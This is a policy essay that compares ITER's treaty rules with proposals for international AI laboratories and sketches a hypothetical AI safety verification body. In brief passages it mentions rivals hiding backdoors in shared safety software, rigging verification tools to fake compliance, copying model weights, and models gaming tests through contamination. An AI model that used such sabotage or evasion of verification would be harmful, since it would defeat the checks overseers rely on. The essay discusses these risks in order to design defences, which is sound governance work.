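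China has been a dependable Member. According to the ITER Organization, in 2024 it paid €61 million in cash, almost the same as the United States, and earned more than twice as much credit for the parts it supplied. The number of Chinese staff rose from 89 at the end of 2020 to 100 five years later, while the number of American staff fell from 49 to 42.

Chinese engineers also play a large part in assembling the machine. In 2019 a consortium led by CNPE, which included the institutes in Hefei and Chengdu and the French company Framatome, won one of the two main assembly contracts. In 2024 it also took on the assembly of the vacuum vessel modules. This experience is hard to get elsewhere, because the most difficult problems at ITER have come from fitting large parts together. The ITER Organization pays for the work from Members' cash contributions, so American, Japanese and European taxpayers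 have helped fund it.

At home, China is building BEST, a smaller tokamak in Hefei that will burn deuterium and tritium. As of 2025, it was due to be completed in 2027. Also in 2025, state companies set up China Fusion Energy with capital of 15 billion yuan, or about $2.1 billion. In 2024 Jean Paul Allain, the head of the US Energy Department's fusion office, estimated that China was spending about $1.5 billion a year on fusion, nearly twice the US federal fusion budget.

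China's largest advantage in fusion is probably that it kept building machines at home while the United States debated whether it could afford both ITER and a national programme. An American critic could still conclude that ITER trained a competitor, since Chinese institutes made superconducting magnets for ITER and BEST needs the same skills. But China had already built an advanced tokamak, EAST, before ITER placed its first orders. Every Member also received the same rights to ITER's inventions, and American companies learned from making some of its hardest parts.

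### The race with China

American officials and companies now describe fusion as a contest. In June 2026 the Energy Department published a plan for commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s, with contributions from more than 800 scientists and engineers. The plan was meant to strengthen American leadership in a global race, according to Xinhua's *U.S. releases roadmap for fusion science, technology* (2026). In September 2025 Bob Mumgaard had asked Congress for $10 billion to speed up commercial fusion and stay ahead of China (AIP, 2025). Mumgaard is the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which would be well placed to receive some of the money.

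The United States has also restricted contact with Chinese researchers. Since April 2025, US law has barred most Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the country's nuclear-weapons laboratories unless they get a waiver. The rule covers Lawrence Livermore, the centre of American laser fusion, but not Oak Ridge. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their general science agreement but limited it to basic research. These measures affect direct cooperation between the two countries but do not change their obligations under the ITER Agreement.

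Rivalry with China may give the United States a reason to stay in ITER. If the United States withdrew, it would lose much of its access to the reactor's results, while China would keep its own. Smith used this argument in 2018 to defend the American contribution. The argument is weaker if Congress comes to believe that American companies will get the same results first, because ITER would then look like an expensive way to duplicate them.

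### Britain chose not to return

Britain took part in ITER through Euratom and was never a Member in its own right. It left Euratom when it left the EU in January 2020. Under the trade agreement that followed, Britain could return to ITER by joining Euratom's research programme. A dispute over Northern Ireland then delayed British participation in EU research for more than two years.

In September 2023 the British government rejoined Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, but stayed out of Euratom's research programme. It said British researchers and companies had lost ground during the long absence, and that its fusion industry preferred a national strategy. It promised up to £650 million for fusion by 2027, and in 2025 the next government announced £2.5 billion over five years. Much of that money supports STEP, a prototype power station planned for Nottinghamshire and due to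 start operating around 2040.

Britain had more fusion expertise to fall back on than most countries. The laboratory at Culham had run JET, the largest European tokamak, for four decades, and several private companies had grown up around it. Experiments at JET ended in December 2023, so the new programme also gave JET's scientists work to move on to.

Some British staff stayed at ITER with the Council's approval. The ITER Organization now counts them with Swiss and Ukrainian staff, a group that fell from 26 people at the end of 2023 to 13 at the end of 2025. Britain's departure did not change Euratom's share of the construction cost, so the remaining EU countries had to cover the whole share.

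### Conviction, sunk cost or low cost

The reviews in the United States show that many scientists still believe in ITER. Belief in the project explains less of the politicians' behavior, since they praised it at hearings but repeatedly gave it less money than it needed.

Money already spent also discourages governments from leaving, although economists would say that only future costs and benefits should count. Even on that basis, ITER's Members have reason to stay, because a Member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs, while one that pays late keeps its vote, its staff and its access to the results. The cheapest option for a government that has lost interest is therefore to stay and pay less. The United States did this from 2016 to 2018 and appears to be doing it again.

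China may find membership cheap for a different reason. It has the same share of construction as the United States but a fusion budget about twice as large, so ITER probably takes a smaller share of that budget. ITER accounted for about 30% of the American fusion budget between 2020 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, and American legislators can easily see what that money would buy at home. China has been able to pay for ITER while building BEST.

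In 2023 Britain could choose more freely than the United States or China, because it owed ITER nothing for future years. It stayed out, even though it had helped pay for the reactor for more than a decade. That suggests the cost of leaving is a large part of why Members stay. But rejoining would also have meant paying for Euratom's wider research programme, and ITER had no credible schedule at the time, so Britain may have had other reasons to stay out.

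## What have AI researchers proposed on ITER's model?

Since at least 2023, AI researchers have cited ITER, nearly always alongside CERN, as evidence that governments can share a large laboratory. Some want a shared AI laboratory to study only how to make AI safe. Others want it to build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, but disagree about whether the United States and China should both belong. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sets out a vision for a "CERN for AI" and lists ITER among other possible analogies. Brundage was unsure whether to keep using the CERN label, because projects that share it could turn out very differently.

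### A laboratory that studies only safety

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an "AI Safety Project" modelled on ITER and CERN. The paper's eleven authors included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The project would have its own engineers and substantial computing power, and would use AI companies' models by agreement. Its staff would work out how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. The paper argued that safety research tends to be underfunded because everyone benefits from it, whoever pays.

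They expected the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, because countries see the risks of AI differently. Membership would need to broaden later so that developers elsewhere would accept the results. Unlike ITER, the project would not have to belong to governments. It would publish its safety findings, but members could jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

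Ho and colleagues warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems, where they can see how those systems work and influence them. Joint appointments could reduce this problem.

The other drawback is that a researcher with access to a model might copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or train an imitation on its answers. Companies would therefore hesitate to open their models to the project, and dangerous technology could spread. Ho and colleagues suggested limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information and matching access to the task. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities through an online connection that hides its weights. They need the weights to study its internal workings, but an older model may be good enough for that. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical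 Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper, examines which kinds of safety research geopolitical rivals could share.

Chatham House, the British think tank, similarly says that a CERN-like body would need access to companies' training data as well as their models. ITER never needed such access, because nobody owned a working reactor of the kind its members wanted to study, so they are building one. A laboratory that only studies safety would depend on companies for the models and data it studies, and a company could withdraw access.

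### Laboratories that build frontier models

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) rejects ITER as a model for building advanced AI. Drawing on a 2024 paper written with Girish Sastry and others, Belfield notes that CERN, the International Space Station and ITER all include geopolitical adversaries. But Belfield sees a "serious disanalogy" because those projects are mainly scientific with little military use, while frontier AI may be a vital strategic asset that rivals would try to steal. Belfield considers a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable".

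This understates how sensitive ITER's tritium technology is, but the contrast still holds. In 1958, governments divided fusion into parts that rivals could safely share and parts they could not, but nobody has done the same for frontier AI.

Belfield's alternative is a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western technology companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter aircraft programme. Britain, EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia could help pay for the computing centres and supply chips, energy and skilled staff. Members would get online access to the finished model, or licensed organisations in each country would receive a copy. The US government would probably make the decisions and consult the others, who could leave if they objected. An ally would then have much less formal power than South Korea or India has in ITER.

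Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a purely American one on seven criteria. In Belfield's own judgment, the plan comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. Belfield also assumes that better models will keep requiring much more computing power, and accepts that the case for the plan would be weaker if better algorithms reduced that need. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers a similar coalition of democracies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with expert-level abilities across most fields.

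Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, reach the opposite conclusion about China. They argue that a race between the two countries is dangerous even before anyone wins, because the side that falls behind has a reason to attack while it still can. The countries could end the race by sharing their best models, which cost almost nothing to copy, but neither government could trust the other to hand over its best one.

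They propose merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best-funded AI laboratory in the world. It would build one model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. Each government would also get about half of the computing power for running the models, because a government that could run only a few copies would gain little from having the same model.

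This works only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of everyone else. Either government could still run a secret national project, staffed by people who had learned from the joint one. Goldstein and Salib expect pooled money and talent to keep the joint laboratory ahead, but without inspections neither government could be sure it was ahead. ITER's members openly run rival fusion programmes, which does little harm because a better tokamak at home does not threaten anyone's security.

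In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose dealing with secret rivals by banning advanced AI development everywhere outside a single consortium. Every country could join, though the most sensitive research might be open to fewer. Members would first share scientific advances, such as new medicines, and later the profits from more general systems.

Governments would enforce the monopoly by ordering cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI had used about twenty times that to train GPT-4, released seven months before the proposal, so the ban would have covered models that already existed. The consortium would start at about GPT-4's level and build stronger models only after proving the current ones safe. Staff would face prison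 for leaking secrets, and the consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to any of this.

Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, focus on how to run an international laboratory. They compare it with an American "AGI Manhattan Project" and look to biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, for rules on operation and decision-making. They also discuss how to prevent leaks and how the international laboratory should respond if it discovers a global security threat. Biosafety rules address leaks, which ITER's rules barely cover because its designers do not have to worry that someone will copy and release the reactor.

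### China's organisation has members but no laboratory

China is the only government that has turned its own proposal into a new organisation with dozens of members. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Eight more soon followed, including Iran and Vietnam, which signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China and Russia are the only ITER members on the list of 37 in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The list also includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa.

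WAICO is open to any state. It has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, and it operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). Its members plan to train people, exchange technology, do joint research and build open-source software. It has no laboratory and no plan to build a frontier model, though the Council can set up further bodies. President Xi Jinping described it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

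The month before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan with 14 other international AI bodies and agreements. Western-led groups such as the G7 tend to choose members with similar values and focus on rights and safety. WAICO is open to any state and prioritizes economic development and access to AI. Guey and colleagues found this combination in just one other case, a 2023 Chinese declaration that WAICO was meant to build on.

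WAICO has attracted members quickly partly because it asks little of them, whereas ITER's members each promised to provide at least an eleventh of a very expensive machine. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited AI capabilities, so they could not contribute much to a joint laboratory. The United States has not joined WAICO, and Belfield's partnership leaves out China.

### Would a laboratory distract from inspections?

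Some campaigners for an AI treaty argue that a joint laboratory would be a distraction. They think the main obstacles to AI safety are weak enforcement and a lack of political will, which more research would not fix. They expect that the laboratory governments are most likely to fund would build models well behind those of the leading companies and have little influence on those companies. A laboratory that did control frontier development would require the companies to merge or stop, which neither they nor their governments seem likely to accept. The campaigners want governments to agree first on "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspectorate like the IAEA. They point to the ozone treaties, in which governments agreed on a general framework and added detailed controls later.

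Ho and colleagues' own assessment supports part of this objection. They judged that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips would help manage the dangers of geopolitical competition, but that safety research would not. ITER's treaty does not provide for inspections, so a laboratory that copied it would not detect secret projects.

One reply is that rivals can work together on the methods inspectors need. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment, which tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites it as a case of adversaries cooperating on verification while competing over weapons. The experiment served a treaty the two governments had signed in 1974, which came into force in 1990. The experiment is therefore good evidence that joint research can make an existing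 agreement easier to check, but weaker evidence that a laboratory can lead to an agreement.

Belfield replies by proposing both an allied laboratory and an International AI Agency. The agency would monitor national rules on frontier AI and eventually inspect data centres, and countries that did not comply could not import the most advanced chips. The laboratory would help the agency because it would have to tell its own members when it was training a model, for how long and with how much computing power. It could share some of this information with China as reassurance. Hausenloy and colleagues also combine the two, since the monopoly they propose would depend on members checking one another's data centres.

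Goldstein and Salib object to the treaty itself. They argue that a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI also loses medicines, inventions and economic growth. This is a good argument against stopping AI development altogether, but it is weaker against narrow red lines, which would leave most uses of AI alone.

Inspection also has problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists the usual criticisms of an "IAEA for AI": the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, software is harder to find than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions do, and governments disagree about its risks. Hatz also cites Baker, a researcher who thinks the problem is manageable if inspectors focus on chips, which are physical objects they can count.

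The distraction argument is strongest against laboratories that would build frontier models, because such a laboratory would need huge sums and years of negotiation and might become one more competitor. The argument is much weaker against a modest programme of joint research on inspection methods, because a treaty would need those methods anyway.

### Are nuclear analogies any use?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of these comparisons say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that states controlled from the start, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies develop most of it. Hatz replies that a loose analogy can still supply concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, or show what to avoid.

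The Baruch Plan of 1946 is an example to avoid. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it preserves one country's lead. This is a problem for Belfield's proposed partnership, which aims to keep the United States and its allies ahead and then offer China reassurance.

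ITER avoids some of these criticisms because it is a civilian project that rivals joined voluntarily. The problem of private ownership still applies, since governments have paid for ITER from the beginning. ITER is also a single case, and nobody can know what its members would have done without it. The search terms Hatz lists include CERN and the IAEA but not ITER, so the review may have missed work that uses ITER as its only precedent.

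### ITER as a name

ITER usually appears in these proposals as one item in a list.

| Proposal | Members | Would it build frontier models? | Use of ITER or other precedents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | US and British governments, companies and civil society first | No | ITER and CERN as general models |
| Belfield | The United States, its allies and companies | Yes | ITER considered and rejected; F-35 preferred |
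| Goldstein and Salib | The United States and China | Yes | ITER not mentioned |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state | Yes, as a monopoly | ITER in footnotes |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Countries willing to coordinate | Probably | Biosafety laboratories |
| WAICO | Any state | No | China's 2023 declaration |

Even researchers who name ITER as a model pay little attention to its rules. Ho and colleagues cite CERN on how members might share inventions, although ITER's treaty has an annex on the subject, written for competing companies in rival countries. Belfield compares the voting rules of the UN Security Council, the IAEA and the International Monetary Fund, and worries about deadlock. ITER combines two of the options Belfield describes. It requires unanimity for the largest decisions and weights votes by contribution for many others.

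Some of the comparisons are also misleading. Hausenloy and colleagues mention ITER as an institution that keeps control of a technology by concentrating it in one place, but ITER's members have free licences to one another's inventions for public research, and China is building its own tokamak. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign proposal, names ITER as an inspiration for a laboratory that would earn money from licences, rented infrastructure and compliance certificates. ITER is funded by its members' contributions and will not sell electricity.

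Goldstein and Salib end their essay with the 1985 Geneva summit, where Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries could unite against an alien invasion. They do not mention that the two leaders also endorsed the fusion cooperation that became ITER.

The problem extends to other precedents. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) complained that people who list precedents for new AI bodies have "seldom interrogated the relevance of these models in any detail". *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for such bodies and sorts them into seven types, including joint research.

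## Which features could an AI safety body use?

In late 2026 the United States and China are discussing AI safety, but not a treaty. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Their presidents met in Washington later that week but made no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The governments did agree to set up a safety channel (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). By November they were planning a dialogue that would include sharing testing methods and a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

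A treaty organisation looks unlikely soon. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how far apart Trump and Xi were on 19 November. Their governments' existing discussions are closest to a small body that develops ways of testing and checking AI, so that is the fairest case to try ITER's rules on.

### Which safety research could rivals share?

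*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks a country takes by doing safety research with a rival. The research might make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It might reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in the country's computer networks. It might also give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then rates four areas of research.

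| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

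Verification means checking a claim someone has made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Checking such a claim seldom improves the model. The main risk is that inspectors in a data centre also see its security systems, or that engineers have to disclose how a chip works in order to build a check into it. A rival could also build a flaw into the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

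Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They scored best because they mostly record what everyone already knows, though governments may try to write standards that favour their own companies.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing centre for safety research can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations, which measure what a model can do, can reveal dangerous knowledge. For example, a good test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon contains expert knowledge of such weapons. Evaluators also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own. Software for running tests is much safer to share than the most sensitive tests.

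These ratings are preliminary. Bucknall and colleagues reached them by reasoning from examples and did not measure how much a rival had gained from any real project.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It advises that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer, and that the two countries could discuss risk management, incident reporting and "red lines" for dangerous behaviour. RAND is concerned that safety methods often make AI more useful. Training a model on human ratings can make it safer, but can also make it follow Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. A more reliable model is also more likely to be used in a weapon. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves, but RAND argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

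The two analyses agree on protocols but differ on technical work. RAND's examples of technical work, though, are training methods, cyberattack tests and research on how models work inside, none of which is a method of verification. A body that worked only on verification, protocols and software for running tests would avoid most of RAND's concerns.

An AI safety body would have many possible tasks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance with limits on AI research, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways of verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists more modest tasks, including audits that protect confidential data and a common form for incident reports, with fields for the systems involved and the severity of the harm.

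### How does AI differ from fusion?

ITER's Members can wait for their results because no fusion plant sells electricity yet, whereas AI already earns money and affects military power. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Sharing a better way of training AI may strengthen an adversary within months, while a country that shares a better magnet joint may lose some sales in the 2040s.

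The United States therefore restricts the hardware. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy is the H200, and exporting it there requires a licence. Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries, so the US government issued a rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is equal to about 760 H200s, based on the chip's published speed.

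Another difference is that private companies own most of the leading AI models, so governments cannot contribute them the way ITER's members contribute magnets. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, discusses how this limits the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. If an institute shared company secrets too freely, companies could stop cooperating unless the law compelled them to. An international body that included a rival power would find it even harder to win their trust.

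Members of an AI safety body would also depend on one another less if they contributed software than ITER's members do by contributing reactor parts. A test suite (a set of tasks with a method of scoring) can be copied for free, unlike a magnet coil, and the other members can keep using it once they have it. A collection of AI tests is also still usable if one member's contribution is missing, whereas ITER's reactor cannot work without every sector of its vacuum vessel.

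AI also changes much faster than ITER's institutions do. In January 2025 the US government issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. That May it announced that it would not enforce the scheme. In November 2026, 22 months after issuing the scheme, it formally withdrew most of it, including a category for controlling the weights of AI models. ITER's export-control group, by contrast, was still reviewing its lists of sensitive items more than three years after it began work.

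### A seat without an expulsion clause

Russia stayed on the ITER Council after 2022 because the ITER Agreement has no expulsion clause. This did not guarantee that anyone would work with Russia. Two German laboratories, for example, kept their Russian shareholders but stopped joint research with Russia.

An AI safety body could promise each founder a permanent seat in the same way, but it would need more protection against a hostile member. A government might lose very little by hiding a flaw in a verification tool or giving its companies the answers to a confidential test, whereas sabotaging ITER would wreck a machine it had spent billions on.

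The treaty could protect a member's seat without guaranteeing its access to everything. It could list a few offences, such as tampering with shared software, and let the other members vote to suspend an offender's access to unpublished material. The list would not include conduct outside the body, even war, because otherwise the promise of a permanent seat would mean little in a crisis.

Voting rules would also have to change. ITER can function with a veto over its total budget and the appointment of its Director-General because those decisions come up only every few years. An AI safety body might have to replace its tests several times a year, so it should make those decisions by majority vote.

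### Leaving with debts unpaid

A Member that leaves ITER still owes its share of the construction cost, so it has little reason to leave early. An AI safety body has no reactor to finish, so the nearest equivalent would be to set budgets for perhaps five years at a time and hold departing members liable for the rest of what they had promised for that period.

A debt in computing time would lose value quickly. If the price of computing halved every two years, a promise to supply a million hours of chip time would cost a quarter as much to fulfil after four years. The treaty should therefore state the debt in money, even if members normally pay it in computing time.

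Collecting the money would be as hard as at ITER, where the Council cannot make a Member pay. Members could each deposit a year's contribution in advance and forfeit it if they left early. This is practical for a body that costs each member tens of millions of dollars a year, but would be very difficult for a project on ITER's scale. The deposit would also need protection from sanctions, which have blocked some of Russia's money for FAIR, one of the German laboratories.

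A deposit would discourage a member from leaving on impulse, but it would not keep in a government that thought the body threatened its security, because the deposit would be trivial compared with what countries spend on AI.

### Tests, computing time and staff instead of magnets

Because Russia contributed to ITER in kind, the ITER Organization did not have to sign contracts with Russian suppliers that sanctions would have forced it to cancel. An AI safety body would benefit in much the same way. If a Chinese institute provided tests as China's contribution, nobody in Europe would have to pay a Chinese supplier for them.

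Such contributions would win less support at home than ITER's do, because a few dozen engineers writing software for an international body would give politicians little reason to defend it.

Quality control would also be harder. An inspector can measure a steel sector and find that its edge is in the wrong place, although ITER found such errors late. It is much harder to tell whether a test misses a dangerous ability by accident or on purpose. The body would need a team from at least two other members to examine each contribution before crediting it.

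An AI safety body would also need a way to value contributions. ITER fixes the credit for each part in advance, but nobody can know beforehand how useful a new AI test will be, and it may become useless once models can pass it easily. The body could instead give credit for staff time and computing time, which would be easier to agree on, plus a modest fixed amount for each test that its reviewers accept.

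### Shared tools and private models

ITER's licence rules would probably transfer to an AI safety body better than anything else in its treaty. Under these rules, members share new inventions, while older secrets stay with their owners. New verification tools would count as generated intellectual property, free to every member. Models, their weights and the companies' training methods would count as background intellectual property and stay with their owners.

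Thurnherr offers a way of dividing the material between the two. It was written for sharing within an international network of safety institutes to which China does not belong, so a body that included rivals would have to be stricter:

- Members should share standards for testing and managing risk, definitions of incidents, and software for running tests.
- They should decide case by case on early research, detailed test methods, forecasts and the results for models already on the market.
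- They should hold back model weights, access to unreleased models and test results for them, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

AI companies could declare their existing knowledge before a project began, as happens at ITER. Getting them to take part would be difficult. An ITER supplier accepts the rules because it wants the contract, but an AI company that already has customers and investors gains little from showing its model to an international body. Governments might have to require participation by law.

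Free licences could also spoil the tests. If a company trains its model on the questions, the model may score well without being any safer. The body would need to publish its methods but keep some questions hidden, even from its members.

### Room for export controls

No Member has to transfer technology to the ITER project if its own export-control laws forbid it. The United States would almost certainly want the same exception before joining an AI safety body with China. The current talks already keep export controls separate from AI safety. Stanciuc reported that Bessent's proposal left out chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text of November's rule to the Treasury, which Bessent heads, and the National Security Council. So far, the US government has managed to tighten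 limits on China's access to chips while seeking to share testing methods with China.

The exception does limited damage at ITER, because most of the reactor is steel, magnets and ordinary electrical equipment, but it could cover almost everything an AI safety body does. A government could restrict computing time, chips, software or model weights, and the law can change quickly. November's rule applied as soon as it was published, although data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence.

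The treaty could limit the damage by requiring a member that withholds something to pay cash in its place, much as ITER does. Members could also promise 90 days' notice of any new restriction on work already under way. I don't expect a government to promise more, because doing so would mean giving up control of its most valuable technology.

### A sanctions exemption written before the crisis

The EU did not exempt ITER from its Russia sanctions by name until April 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. By then the machine was half built and Europe had a lot to lose. During a war, governments would have much less reason to rescue a small AI safety body, so its founders should write the exemption while relations are tolerable.

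Each member could write the exemption into its domestic law and name the permitted activities, such as paying contributions, employing seconded staff, holding technical meetings and exchanging tools on a published list. The exemption should explicitly cover banks and cloud-computing companies, because legal permission alone was not enough to secure a ship for Russia's magnet coil in 2022, and a bank may refuse a lawful payment if checking it costs more than the fee.

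A parliament can repeal an exemption it has passed, but that takes a vote, whereas without an exemption cooperation stops unless somebody acts to save it. Publishing the tools would offer further protection. American export rules generally do not apply to software that anyone can download, so members could keep using and improving the tools even if governments banned direct contact between their institutes.

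### A hypothetical body with five members

Suppose the United States, China, the EU, Britain and India set up a body in 2028 to develop tools for evaluation and verification. Each contributes $40 million a year, but in different forms.

| Annual contribution, millions of dollars | Test suites and software | Computing time | Staff | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 10 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
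| China | 12 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| EU | 8 | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Britain | 18 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| India | 10 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 58 | 66 | 36 | 40 |

The body publishes its verification tools and incident forms. It does not build AI models or hold other developers' model weights. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, its computing budget would cover the rental of about 3,000 H200 chips all year. If Chinese companies used a fifth of these, or about 600, they would stay below the American threshold of 760, provided that the data centre had no other Chinese customers.

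The body encrypts the hidden test questions and splits the key into five parts, one for each member. Unlocking the questions takes at least four parts, so no government can read them alone or block a test alone. The test runs inside a sealed computing environment that hides the questions from the company whose model is being tested. Bucknall and colleagues report that early trials of such environments suggest they can keep test data private.

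Members can split the key to part of the software so that several of them are needed to use that part. This takes almost no resources and restores some of the mutual dependence found in ITER, though it cannot make copied software scarce again.

### The same body under sanctions

Suppose that in an AI safety body's third year, a military clash at sea leads the United States, the EU and Britain, but not India, to sanction Chinese state institutions. China keeps its seat because the treaty has no way to remove it. But if the founders wrote no exemption from sanctions, banks stop China's payments, Chinese staff go home, and the Western members end their joint projects with Chinese institutes.

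China would get hardly any leverage from its contributions in kind. Its computing time, staff and cash are worth $28 million a year, which the other four members could replace by paying $7 million more each. They would lose the next $12 million worth of Chinese tests but keep everything already delivered. Russia had much more leverage at ITER in 2022 because replacing its parts would have taken years.

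China would still owe its debt, and a deposit would cover the first year it failed to pay. The licences would apply as written. Every member would keep the tools it had received, which would preserve the work but prevent any member from using it as leverage.

A sanctions exemption would make the most difference, because Chinese staff could stay on the permitted projects and China could keep paying. The export-control exception lets the United States cut off China's access to American computing time without breaking the treaty. The body would then lose some joint experiments but carry on with protocols, incident forms and published verification tools. The split key also helps, because the three sanctioning members cannot open the hidden questions without China or India. India's position would matter a great deal, as India's and China's did when Europe considered excluding Russia from ITER.

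A long interruption would harm an AI safety body more than it would harm ITER, where the late arrival of Russia's coil made little difference. After six months without new tests, the body could be measuring abilities that every new model already has.

The other four would still be unable to replace China's consent to verification. A method for verifying what happens in Chinese data centres is no use unless China trusts it, and China is unlikely to trust a tool that its engineers have not examined. The same is true of the United States. The body therefore does need a contribution from every member for verification, but no member can give its consent in advance.

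### Should a member be impossible to expel?

The best argument for permanent membership is that countries need to check an adversary's promises far more than a friend's, so a body that expelled its adversaries would lose much of its purpose. It would do so at the worst time, when an AI accident in one country could look like an attack to another. Expulsion can be quick, as Russia's from the Council of Europe was, but nobody knows how long rebuilding technical contacts would take after a similar break over AI.

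RAND's history of nuclear locks supports this argument. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Earlier contact between experts helped make that possible. The lack of such contact with China and Pakistan impeded sharing with them, even where circumstances otherwise favoured it. A permanent seat would keep experts in contact even in years when their governments had little other contact.

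One argument against keeping a hostile government as a member is that it would learn in meetings what inspectors look for and could work out how to hide it. It could also slow down useful work, and point to its membership as evidence of good behaviour while breaking its promises elsewhere. Critics already make similar complaints about Russia's place in ITER. An AI safety body would have less excuse for keeping such a member, because the others could carry on for an extra $7 million each, whereas ITER could not replace Russia nearly so easily. The other members might also behave worse if they saw that nobody lost a seat for cheating.

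Part of RAND's example supports the critics. American officials were reluctant to share the locks with Pakistan partly because they feared it would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, a country that got better safety tools from the body might feel confident enough to deploy AI in riskier places.

I find the case for permanent membership stronger than the case against it when a body publishes most of its work and never handles unreleased models. A hostile member would learn little that it could not download, and the others could still suspend its access to the hidden tests if it tampered with them. That case is weaker for a laboratory that builds frontier models, because a hostile member could copy the model in a day, and removing it from the Council would not get the copy back. Such a laboratory would need to decide whom to trust before it opened, and its members would have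 to trust one another more than ITER's Members ever have.
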